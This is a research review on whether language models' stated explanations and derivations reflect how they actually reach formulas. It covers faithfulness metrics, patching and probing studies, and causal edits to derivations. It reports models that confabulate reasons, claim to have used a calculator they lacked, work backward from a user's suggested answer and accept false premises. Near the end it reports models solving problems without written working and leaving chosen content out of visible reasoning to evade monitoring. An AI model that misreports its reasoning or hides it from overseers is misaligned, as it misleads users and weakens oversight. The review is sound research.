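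Much of the resistance depended on the text in the model's context. When the first turn gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, but six almost always objected with or without the reasons. However, the choice between chatbot replies is partly a matter of taste, whereas a model can check a formula by working it out again.

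*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a cleaner case of models making up a reason afterwards. The experimenters told models to secretly choose one of ten options. No particular choice existed at that point, because every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. Once a model had named an option, its explanations supported that option. In a control, the experimenters put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the model gave that reason. So a model may give a reason even when it had none before, but it can also report a real one when the text contains it.

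Models also tend to keep an answer that is presented as their own. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model corrected its own wrong answer unprompted 8.5% of the time when the answer was shown as its previous turn, compared with 21.4% without this reminder. Studies disagree on whether the answer has to be the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found no such tendency when the answer was attributed to a different model. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, most of the effect that helped models keep correct answers remained when the text was not the model's own. A sensible control for planted formulas would therefore be to attribute the same formula to a colleague.

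In the largest mathematical study, *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), the user's request contains the false result. The study used 504 problems from 2025 competitions, altered so that the statement to be proved was false and checked by an olympiad medalist. Some require a proof that a plausible but wrong number is the answer. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%.

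On problems that call for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 47.7% of the time when it had failed to solve the original, and 21.5% of the time when it had solved it. Difficulty matters here too, but being able to prove the true result didn't always stop GPT-5 from writing an argument for a false one, perhaps because the request told it that the statement was true.

Models sometimes work out the correct solution even when asked for a wrong one. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models a wrong answer from a simulated student and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. In one problem, Julia has some spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. Claude Sonnet 4 set up the right equation, found that she started with 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification to reach the student's answer of 4. They also gave models a student's flawed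 working with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without fixing the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 still returned to the correct answer about 70% of the time, which would be unlikely if it had little grasp of the problem.

A fluent defense of a planted formula shows that the model can justify a formula it didn't produce. It could also be explaining its ordinary answers after the fact, but the defense doesn't show that this is what usually happens. A person who can argue either side of a debate may still have reasons for her own opinion. If the model objects to the planted formula, it may have worked the problem out again, or it may be reacting to text unlike what it would have written. A researcher could test this by planting a correct formula in an unusual form, such as (n² - n)/2 for handshakes. A model that objects to this one too is probably reacting to the style.

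Researchers can also plant a mistake in a model's internal state instead of in the text. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that was asked for a haiku about a quark while the experimenters inserted the concept "antibiotic". In its reasoning, the model wrote that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, and it produced a haiku about antibiotics. The user had made no such correction. The inserted concept changed both the poem and the model's stated reason for it, so the two had a common source, but the reason was still false.

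## Tracing what the formula and the explanation depend on

In the haiku experiment, the researchers knew the common source of the poem and the stated reason because they had inserted it themselves. With an ordinary reply, researchers have to look for a common source. They can alter the question and see whether the answer and the explanation get worse together, or they can search the model's internal state for a result that both depend on.

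### Disturbing the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues did the first study of this kind. They trained T5, a model with 220 million weights, to answer multiple-choice questions and explain its answers. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A person had explained "have fun" by writing that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

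In a test they call robustness equivalence, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the question's words, and increased it until the model broke down. If the answer and the explanation are closely connected, they should break down at about the same level of noise. The researchers scored the explanations by training one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and an explanation, then measuring how much the explanation improved accuracy.

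T5's accuracy on CoS-E v1.0, a set of commonsense questions, fell most between noise variances of 15 and 20, and the quality of its explanations was lowest at 20. At a variance of 15, T5 still gave the right answer and explained that people who share a hamburger meal only want to enjoy themselves. At 30, it just repeated "a indigestion". Two other sets of questions gave similar results.

However, the scoring method itself partly produces this result. When T5 picks a wrong answer, its explanation supports that answer, so it misleads the model that reads it and gets a low score. Even without noise, T5's explanations lowered that model's accuracy by about six percentage points. T5 also writes its answer first, so an explanation may go wrong simply because it follows a garbled answer.

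The other test, feature importance agreement, measures whether the same words in the question matter to both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change to each word would affect each output. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to one output, retrained the model on the masked text, and checked the effect on the other output. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation made the answers worse than masking random words did, and the same was true the other way around.

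Wiegreffe and colleagues consider these properties necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. In the handshake problem, a joint match would pass both tests, because enough noise in "shakes hands" would stop the model from recalling the passage that contains the formula and the double count. Two separate matches would also pass if the same words triggered both. The properties may not be necessary either. With moderate noise, a model might still work out that each pair shakes hands once and write the short formula, but make mistakes in the longer explanation.

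### Comparing the contribution of each word

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares the two outputs without adding noise. Its measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the words of the question, and the payoff is the probability of the next token. To estimate a word's share, a program hides random groups of words and records how much the probability changes, on average, when it puts that word back.

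The program divides each word's contribution by the total size of all the contributions, then averages over the tokens of the output. The result is one list of contributions for the answer, a, and another for the explanation, e. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (|a| × |e|)

The score is 1 if the words contribute in the same proportions to both outputs, around 0 if the proportions are unrelated, and negative if the words that favor one output tend to count against the other. Suppose "shakes hands", "every other" and "people" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the formula, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. Then a · e = 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, each list has a length of √0.46, and the score is 0.21 / 0.46 = 0.46.

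Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Falcon-40B, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. For explanations written after the answer, average scores on three tasks ranged from -0.19 to 0.25. Models trained for chat mostly scored higher than their base versions. For example, Mistral 7B's score rose from -0.08 to 0.18 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models did not score consistently higher.

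These low scores don't necessarily mean that the answers and explanations have separate sources, because CC-SHAP gives every token of an explanation the same weight. In "this counts each handshake twice", "twice" is the word that bears on the halving, and grammar largely determines the rest. Averaging over all the tokens could hide a real connection between "twice" and the formula.

A high score is also ambiguous, since the same words can trigger two separate matches, one for the formula and one for the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this and argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. Even when the answer and the explanation agree, they argue, the model might use entirely different weights to produce each.

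In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked CC-SHAP and six other measures on cases where they had supplied the model's reasons. One question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the answer is 2. If the researchers tell the model that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the answer is still 2, but for a different reason. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that fits what they told the model.

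Guessing would pick the right explanation half the time. On the counting questions, CC-SHAP picked it 55% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 47% with Gemma-2-9B. On analogies, it reached 90% with Gemma, but the researchers' check suggested that the models had not reliably taken in the altered facts for that task. None of the seven measures beat guessing on every task with both models.

Another drawback of hiding words is that it produces text unlike anything the model normally reads. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, instead replaced a few words so that the question still read naturally but had a different answer. They then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time to map where it mattered to the original answer, and made a second map for the explanation.

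They compared the maps with the same cosine formula. For six versions of Google's Gemma 2, the scores ranged from -0.06 to 0.51, and chat training usually raised them. The results often differed from CC-SHAP's. On one task, the smallest chat model scored 0.98 with CC-SHAP and 0.44 with the maps.

Comparing maps gets closer to the computation, but it can only show that the formula and the explanation depend on the same places. The internal state at "shakes hands" may hold the topic, the grammar of the sentence and the fact that each handshake involves two people. The formula could use one of these and the explanation another. Also, when the models in this study wrote their explanations, their input included their own answers.

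### Replacing one result inside the model

Eftekharizadeh points out that people who use explanations to debug a model, or to judge its reasons, assume some causal connection between the computation that produces the explanation and the one that produces the answer. The most direct way to look for this connection is to change a single intermediate result and see what happens to both outputs. In the handshake problem, a natural result to change is whether order matters, meaning whether "A shakes hands with B" and "B shakes hands with A" count as two events or one.

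A researcher would collect counting problems in which order matters, such as the presents problem, and others in which it doesn't, and look for a part of the model's internal state that differs between the two kinds. She would then give the model the handshake problem and replace that part with its value from a problem in which order matters.

In one run, the model would continue from "the number of handshakes is n(n-1)", and she would measure whether the patch had made "/2" less likely. In a separate run with the same patch, the model would continue from "adding up everyone's handshakes counts each one", and she would compare the probabilities of "twice" and "once". An explanation can be worded in many ways, so she would fix its opening to let a single token determine which reason the model gives.

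If the patch makes both "/2" and "twice" less likely, the formula and the explanation have a common source. The choice of patch can then help distinguish a shared process from a joint match. Suppose the patch comes from a problem about a football league in which every team plays every other team at home and away. If the model stops halving but still writes about handshakes, the patch has carried over a fact about counting. Few if any training texts say that order matters for handshakes, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the new formula and explanation together. If the model starts writing about fixtures, the patch has carried over the topic, and perhaps a recalled passage with it.

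She would need two controls. A patch from another problem in which order doesn't matter, such as the one about ropes between buoys, should leave both outputs unchanged, and a random change of the same size should too.

No one appears to have published this experiment for a formula and its justification. The closest experiment is in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which studied models trained to explain their own behavior. The researchers patched the internal state at matching positions in two runs, one in which the model responded to an input and one in which it explained its behavior on that input. They measured how far each patch moved the output toward the output for a different input, where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant a complete switch.

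Patches that changed the behavior more also changed the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a comparison model whose explanations fit its own behavior no better than they fit the original model's. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use the same parts of its internal state to act and to explain.

The correlation of 0.527 does not show that the behavior and the explanation depend on a shared result. Some words in an input affect almost any output and others affect almost none, so patching one position at a time would produce some correlation even if the behavior and the explanation came from separate matches. This may account for part of the 0.527. The patches also replaced everything the model held at a position, including its record of the word itself. These models were also specially trained to explain themselves, so the result may not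 extend to an ordinary chatbot.

### Looking for what the explanation mentions

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) take a concept from a model's explanation and look for it in the internal state that produced the answer. One of their questions is which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model that reasons its way to "Sweden" has to identify Ingmar Bergman first. If its explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers use a tool that translates parts of the internal state into words and check whether his name appears.

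They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and a Mistral model. When the models answered correctly, their explanations named the right intermediate person or thing 58% to 78% of the time, but the tool found it in the internal state only 48% to 65% of the time. Some models may therefore have explained a step they never took, going straight from *Persona* to Sweden much as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Or the tool may have missed the name. Since the models answered only 7% to 22% of the questions correctly, their correct answers may not be typical of how they work.

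In another experiment, the models sorted news articles and legal documents into categories. Bhan and colleagues weakened each concept that an explanation mentioned and measured whether the model became less sure of its answer. When the Mistral model had classified a legal document correctly, 95% of the concepts in its explanations affected its confidence in the answer. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was 53%.

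This is causal evidence that those explanations mentioned something the model had used. But the researchers did not check whether weakening a concept also changed the explanation. A model could halve the handshake count because it has worked out that each pair shakes hands once, then take its explanation from a textbook passage that makes the same point. That explanation would pass this test even though the model's reasoning did not produce it.

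### Values that a model holds but does not use

Reading a value from a model's internal state is weak evidence that the model computed it, let alone used it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) demonstrates this with a digit that the model only had to copy. Merin made ten versions of each of 77 word problems, changing only one digit, so any difference between the internal states at the end of the ten prompts must come from that digit.

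Researchers usually look for a value in a model's internal state with a probe, a simple program trained to read it. An ordinary probe, which uses the internal state from one prompt at a time, identified the digit 12% to 27% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A probe that could compare the ten versions averaged at least 79% in each of the four models. The internal state therefore contained the digit, even though the ordinary probe usually failed to identify it.

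A successful probe can be misleading too. In one model, the better probe could identify a color word in an irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time. If every word can be detected this way, a probe that seems to find a computed value may only be detecting the words that the value depends on. In the handshake experiment, a probe for whether order matters might only be distinguishing "gives a present" from "shakes hands".

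The researcher could avoid this with problems that use nearly the same words. "Each person phones every other person once" and "each pair of people has one phone call" both mention people and phones, but order matters only in the first, so the model has to combine the words to tell them apart.

Merin's protocol applies several checks of this kind to arithmetic. The value must be easier to read from the model's state than it would be if the state held only copies of the inputs. The state must also favor a + b when the problem adds and a - b when it subtracts, by a larger margin than a general mixture of the numbers would produce. Finally, replacing the value must change the output.

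Before replacing a value, Merin removes the part that merely copies the input. Otherwise, a patch meant to change whether order matters could work just by making the model act as if the input had contained "presents". In a set of two-step sums, replacing the trace of a copied digit changed the intermediate result the model then wrote in 96% of pairs, while replacing the trace of the intermediate result itself, with the copy removed, changed it in only 2%.

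The clearest demonstration uses the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which Qwen2.5-7B completes without naming the country. Merin replaced the model's representation of the country with another country's, using 1,038 cities that the model had learned about. Making this replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, while a random change of the same kind had almost no effect. At the last word of the prompt, a probe could still identify the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onward, but replacing the country's representation there never changed the answer. Replacing the entire state at that position also had no effect up to layer 20.

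A researcher who probed only the end of the prompt would have found the right country in a place where the model didn't use it. This result suggests that the positions around the end of the film's title, where Bhan and colleagues looked, are a better place to probe. But finding Bergman's name there doesn't show that the model used it to reach Sweden.

Merin's work also raises the possibility that a model stores no intermediate result. When Qwen2.5-7B did two-step sums without writing any working, Merin replaced the whole internal state at all five positions between the first sum and the point just before the answer. If the model had carried the result of the first sum forward through those positions, the answer should have changed to match. It did so in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original digits. In a further test 8% of answers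 changed, so the model may carry the result forward weakly in some form, but it mostly seems to go back to the original numbers when it is about to answer.

If models treat counting problems the same way, a model might use the question to work out whether order matters twice, once for the formula and once for the explanation. Changing the source of one would then not affect the other, so they would count as separate even though the model had recalled neither. The evidence from two-step sums comes from a single model, and that model did hold the intermediate result at the city's name in the test with cities, so the behavior may depend on the task.

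### More than one circuit for the same task

Another approach is to find the circuit that produces the formula and the one that produces the explanation, and count the connections they share. A circuit usually contains no more than about 5% of the connections between a model's components. A large overlap might suggest a shared process, but it could also occur because the formula and the explanation are about the same topic, as with overlapping document rankings.

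A small overlap is even harder to interpret, because one task can have many circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for another and penalized the search program for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each circuit gave the right name every time with all other connections switched off. When the researchers ran the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

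If the circuits for the formula and the explanation shared only 4% of their connections, that would not show that they were separate processes, because two circuits for the formula alone might overlap just as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one of many that can do the task, and that researchers should stop calling it the mechanism behind the task.

It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. The search program can select from more than 32,000 connections, so it might assemble a working circuit from parts that contribute little when the whole model is running. Chen and colleagues believe the circuits are active in normal operation. But when they switched off the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. This happened even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289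 connections were still on. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are unusually important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model doesn't interfere.

A fair comparison would therefore need a baseline. A researcher could search for the formula's circuit several times from different random starting points, then check whether those circuits overlap less with the explanation's circuits than with one another. She could also test whether the model can still produce the explanation using only the formula's circuit. Hanna and colleagues used both kinds of comparison because earlier work had shown that the two can give different results, as they did for tasks of linguistic form. The circuits for a formula and its explanation might likewise share few connections, yet each might be partly able to perform the other's task.

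Most of these circuits describe how a model handles a whole class of prompts, whereas a user wants to know about a particular reply. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind the answer to a single question. They found that in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections, a circuit with 1.3% of the connections could recover about 60% of the model's performance on an average multiple-choice question. The connections behind the other 40% could easily include some that the formula and the explanation share.

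The search is also unreliable when run on a single question. For one GPT-2 prompt, the standard method found no working circuit, but it found small working ones when Wu and Barez gave it paraphrases of the prompt. So if a search finds no circuit common to the formula and the explanation, it may have missed one.

Patching a single result avoids some of these problems. If patching the model's result for whether order matters changes both "/2" and "twice", both depend on that result, whichever connections carry it. A patch that has no effect is less informative, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that could complete 87% of the sentences correctly by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.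 Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

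## Derivations written before the formula

When a model writes a derivation before its formula, researchers can edit the derivation and see whether the formula changes. They don't need access to the model's internal state, because the derivation is ordinary text. This test can show that the model used the derivation, but not what process produced the derivation.

### Editing the derivation and the prompt

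Suppose a model has written that each of n people shakes n-1 hands, that n(n-1) counts every handshake twice, and so we must divide by two. A researcher stops the model there, changes "twice" to "three times" and "two" to "three", and lets it continue. If it writes n(n-1)/3, the formula depends on the written derivation. If it still writes n(n-1)/2, the formula has another source, such as recall or a new calculation from the question.

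A researcher can also leave the derivation unchanged and add a misleading remark to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is n(n-1)." If the model then writes n(n-1) directly below a derivation that divides by two, the remark must have affected the formula without going through the derivation.

Bao and colleagues ran both experiments in 2024 on four models of the time, using six arithmetic, word-problem and logic tasks. To corrupt a mathematical derivation, they replaced its numbers with random digits. To change the prompt, they reworded the instructions or suggested a wrong answer. They also tried giving the model a perfect derivation. GPT-3.5 answered this share of questions correctly on three of the tasks:

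| Condition | Word problems | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own derivation | 74.2% | 45.4% | 78.2% |
| Corrupted derivation | 1.8% | 0% | 76.4% |
| Perfect derivation | 100% | 63.8% | 76.8% |
| Own derivation, with a wrong answer suggested | 74.6% | 41.2% | 22.8% |

The answer followed the derivation on word problems, and the suggestion made no difference. On addition, the suggestion sharply lowered accuracy, while the quality of the derivation hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 got only 19.8% of the sums right when the prompt suggested a wrong total, even when it was given a perfect derivation. When the models wrote their own derivations for addition, more than 60% of GPT-3.5's wrong ones still ended in the right answer, as did 74% of GPT-4's. Both models seem to have added some other way while writing out the school method, much as Claude described carrying the one.

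The two edits distinguish four causal structures. In a causal chain, only the derivation affects the answer. In a common cause, only the instructions affect it, so the derivation is more like an explanation of an answer the model was already likely to give. In a full connection, both affect the answer, and in isolation, neither does. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025 and added reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before their visible steps. The table shows the share of model-task pairs with each structure.

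| Structure | Bao and colleagues, 24 pairs | Fu and colleagues, ordinary models, 30 pairs | Fu and colleagues, reasoning models, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 17% | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 21% | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | 42% | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | 21% | 27% | 3% |

The derivation therefore detectably affected the answer in 93% of the pairs with reasoning models and 53% of the pairs with ordinary models.

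The type of training seems to matter more than the hidden reasoning itself. QwQ-32B, which its developers trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, had a causal chain on five of six tasks. Three models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning each had one on three tasks, no better than an ordinary model of QwQ's size. Fu and colleagues also trained a small model on checkable mathematics problems. It had a causal chain on one task before the training and on four afterwards, although its average accuracy rose only from 59% to 62%. The training also made it less easily distracted by irrelevant facts, such as "given that a = 7 and b = -5" in a question that uses neither letter. The model lost 39% of its accuracy when such facts were added before the training, and about 17% afterwards.

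These results fit the earlier argument that rewarding correct answers favors derivations that help produce them. But the classifications are unstable. Seven of the 24 pairs of models and tasks in the 2024 study have a different structure in the 2025 study. For example, GPT-4 on word problems moved from a causal chain to isolation, because corrupting its derivations in the second study lowered its accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The second study used slightly different edits, and the model may have changed too.

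Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as a sign that the model has memorized the answer. GPT-4 may instead have noticed the corrupted numbers and corrected them. A student who copies a friend's solution and fixes a mistake in it is still using the solution, but in this experiment she would appear to have ignored it.

An answer that does follow the corrupted derivation can also mislead, because the last line of a derivation often contains the answer. When the digits in that line were replaced, GPT-3.5 may have copied the wrong number, whether or not it used the earlier lines. My handshake edit would have the same problem if it changed only the final division.

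A safer test is to change an early line, such as the number of hands each person shakes, delete everything after it, and see whether the new formula reflects the change.

In three of the five reasoning models, the hidden reasoning significantly affected the answer in most tasks, separately from the visible steps. DeepSeek-R1's answers depended mainly on the visible steps. It got 99.0% of multiplications right, compared with 98.8% when the researchers corrupted parts of its hidden reasoning but kept the visible steps, and 65.2% when they corrupted parts of the visible steps but kept the hidden reasoning. The hidden reasoning may still have determined what the visible steps contained, which the experiment couldn't test because the researchers held those steps fixed.

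### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its working before the answer, to see where the steps came from. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph of its features showed that it found the square root of 64, as its working implied.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. The researchers caution that their method could have missed something, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

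In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine as one step in a problem. The next step was to multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested 4, the 5 or the division, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested other answers, it produced working that led to those instead. In the square root problem, by contrast, the model always settled on 8, whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

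The invented cosine shows that the editing experiments can miss a derivation written to fit an answer. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the model's working, the model might well have multiplied by 5 and answered 3. If they had kept the working and changed only the user's suggestion, the answer might have stayed at 4. Bao and colleagues would then have found a causal chain, their ideal structure, even though the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to write the derivation.

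A model could do the same with a formula it recalls. To detect this, a researcher has to change the suggestion and then let the model write a new derivation, rather than keep the old one fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and their method couldn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

### Correct formulas from broken derivations

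Even without an intervention, a derivation can show that the formula came from another source, if it contains a mistake that should have led to a different formula. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, looked for such cases in quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics. Their QFT-Bench test has 75 problems at graduate to early research level, each with a formula as its answer. Twelve of the 39 models they tested scored above 95%.

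Claude Opus 5 then judged whether each correct answer followed from the derivation above it. On average, 7.2% did not. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. Within a model family, more accurate models generally had lower rates.

One of the Llama failures is easy to follow without knowing the physics. The problem asks for the determinant of a two-by-two table whose entries depend on two quantities, h and c. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is b, d, the determinant is ad - b². Llama 4 Maverick had

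- a = 4h + c/2
- b = 6h
- d = 28h² + 8h, from its own calculation.

When it filled in the table, however, it wrote d = 4h(2h+1), which is 8h² + 4h, and described this as a simplification. This isn't equal to the expression it had calculated. With h = 1 and c = 1, the calculated value of d is 36 and the value in the table is 12. The calculated value gives a determinant of 4.5 × 36 - 36 = 126, while the value in the table gives 4.5 × 12 - 36 = 18, which is correct.

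So the model's final formula, 2h(16h² + 2ch - 10h + c), was right because the model had replaced its own wrong result with the right one, without giving a calculation. The formula is the Kac determinant, which is standard textbook material, so the model may well have memorized the entry.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when asked for the central charge, a quantity that in this problem depends on a number λ. The last expression before its answer simplifies to 2 for every λ. The model then mentioned "careful sign tracking" that "many references confirm" and gave the correct formula, -12λ² + 12λ - 2. For λ = 2 this is -26, a value familiar from string theory.

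A model can also derive the correct formula and then give a wrong one. One problem specified the normalization of a conserved charge, which made the correct answer Q/e + θeg/8π². Kimi-K3 derived this, then multiplied it by e to match the usual convention and answered Q + θe²g/8π². Liu and colleagues call this a strong-prior error, in which a familiar result overrides the problem's terms or the model's derivation. Such errors made up 23.4% of the failures of the better half of the models and 13.4% of the failures of the rest. The share was higher for the better models because they made fewer conceptual mistakes.

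Kimi-K3 wrote a sound derivation before giving its formula, but the derivation didn't determine the final formula. A grader who checked only the derivation would have marked it correct.

The average of 7.2% is less certain than these examples. Three physicists checked 60 replies, and Opus 5, the judge, agreed with them on whether the derivation supported the answer only 73% of the time. Errors this frequent could create or hide much of a 7% effect, though they are less likely to explain the gap between the Llama models and the strongest ones. Liu and colleagues also left out replies with too little derivation to assess, which would include those where a model recalled a formula and wrote it down with no working. The rate therefore misses some of the clearest candidates for recall.

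### Guessed formulas

A derivation can also skip an essential step without making any mistake. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking and defines it as reaching the correct answer by replacing an essential step, one the problem was designed to test, with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. Examples are searching for a number that fits, extending a pattern from a few cases, and stating a formula from memory when the problem calls for a derivation.

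Whether a step is a hack depends on its role in the derivation. A step isn't a hack just because it uses an unusual method, cites an established theorem or tries every possible case. A chemistry student can legitimately try iron in an equation she has derived from the data if she then rules out the other metals. If she instead remembers a likely compound and checks that one number fits, she hasn't identified the compound, because she hasn't ruled out the alternatives.

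In one of the physics cases, the model produced a formula and its justification separately. The problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. A real derivation takes only a few steps. The tension in such a rope is proportional to the stretch, and the horizontal part of the tension is the same everywhere, so equal masses of rope cover equal horizontal distances. The weight is therefore spread evenly in the horizontal direction, as on the deck of a suspension bridge, and the curve is a parabola.

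The model got stuck on the tension. It wrote "let's recall known fact", stated that the rope forms a parabola, and added, "I've seen this." It gave a two-line justification only after that, though a casual reader would take the whole passage for a derivation.

In another case, the model had to find the longest route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It wrote that for n = 2m points the maximum "is known to be" 2m² - 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. The three successful checks are some evidence for the formula, but they don't explain why it holds.

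To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They then built an automatic judge from three language models, barring each from voting on its own solutions. It flagged these shares of solutions:

| Problems | Flagged as hacked |
|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% |
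| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 37.4% |

These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, because the judge didn't know which answers were correct. Among correct answers to the competition and expert-level problems, the rate ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model. Newer versions usually, but not always, took fewer shortcuts. In a separate comparison, the rate for Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

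Guessed formulas made up 66% of the 139 physics solutions flagged as hacks, and 44% of those flagged in mathematics. The sorting into types is rough. In a test of an earlier version of the judge, the judge and the experts chose the same type for only about half of the solutions that both considered hacked.

The judge found 61% of the hacks that the experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore treat all their rates as lower bounds, but at those error rates the judge would undercount hacks only if more than about 30% of solutions were hacked, which may not be true of the best models. However, the 17% figure is probably too high, because the labeled sample contained extra suspicious solutions. When the researchers corrected for the sampling, using the earlier version of the judge, their estimates for the three strongest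 models they had labeled went up in every subject.

The low rate for textbook problems is weak evidence of whether models work out familiar formulas. The judge is given only the text, so it can't detect a joint match, which looks like a complete derivation. It detects recall mainly when the model reproduces the formula but not the reason for it, which is more likely with obscure problems.

### Telling models to derive the answer

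Ren and colleagues also instructed models not to take shortcuts. The strictest version required a model to name its method in advance, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any was a guess.

| Result on hard problems | Ordinary prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Flagged as hacked | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Correct and not flagged | 34.7% | 31.3% |
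| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Correct answers with a proper derivation became slightly less common overall, and the models declined to answer instead. If the models had been able to derive the formulas they guessed, such answers should have become more common. This suggests that for many of these problems the model had the formula but no justification for it.

There were exceptions. On competition mathematics, telling models to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised the share of correct, unflagged solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models had evidently guessed formulas they could derive. Strict instructions can also discourage honest work, and in physics that share fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

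An instruction of this kind changes what a model writes, and perhaps how it solves the problem. When a model labels a step "derived", it is reporting on its own process, and the label is open to the same doubts as other such reports. The rise in refusals is better evidence that the process changed, because a model that was only disguising its guesses could have kept its correct answers.

### Working that the model doesn't write down

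When a correct formula follows a broken or missing derivation, the model may have recalled the formula, or it may have worked it out in its internal state and written up the reasoning badly. In the second case, the formula comes from reasoning about the problem, but the written derivation is a poor record of that reasoning.

This explanation has become more plausible as models have improved. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's results for mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models the institute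 had tested before could solve only problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

A model that can do this could derive the handshake formula, or the one for guests who arrive in threes, before writing anything. If this ability keeps improving, written derivations will become less reliable evidence of how models find their formulas.

The institute also explicitly asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, a missing step in a written derivation doesn't prove that the model skipped it.

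*Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes an experiment in which eleven models received hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but to use a hint that required real computation, they had to write the computation out. At least for those models and tasks, hard steps tended to show up in the text.

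In QFT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found fewer broken derivations from stronger models, which also counts against unwritten working as the main explanation. Stronger models should be better at unwritten working, so if it caused most of the broken derivations, we might expect stronger models to produce more of them. This evidence isn't decisive, because stronger models may also write up their results more carefully.

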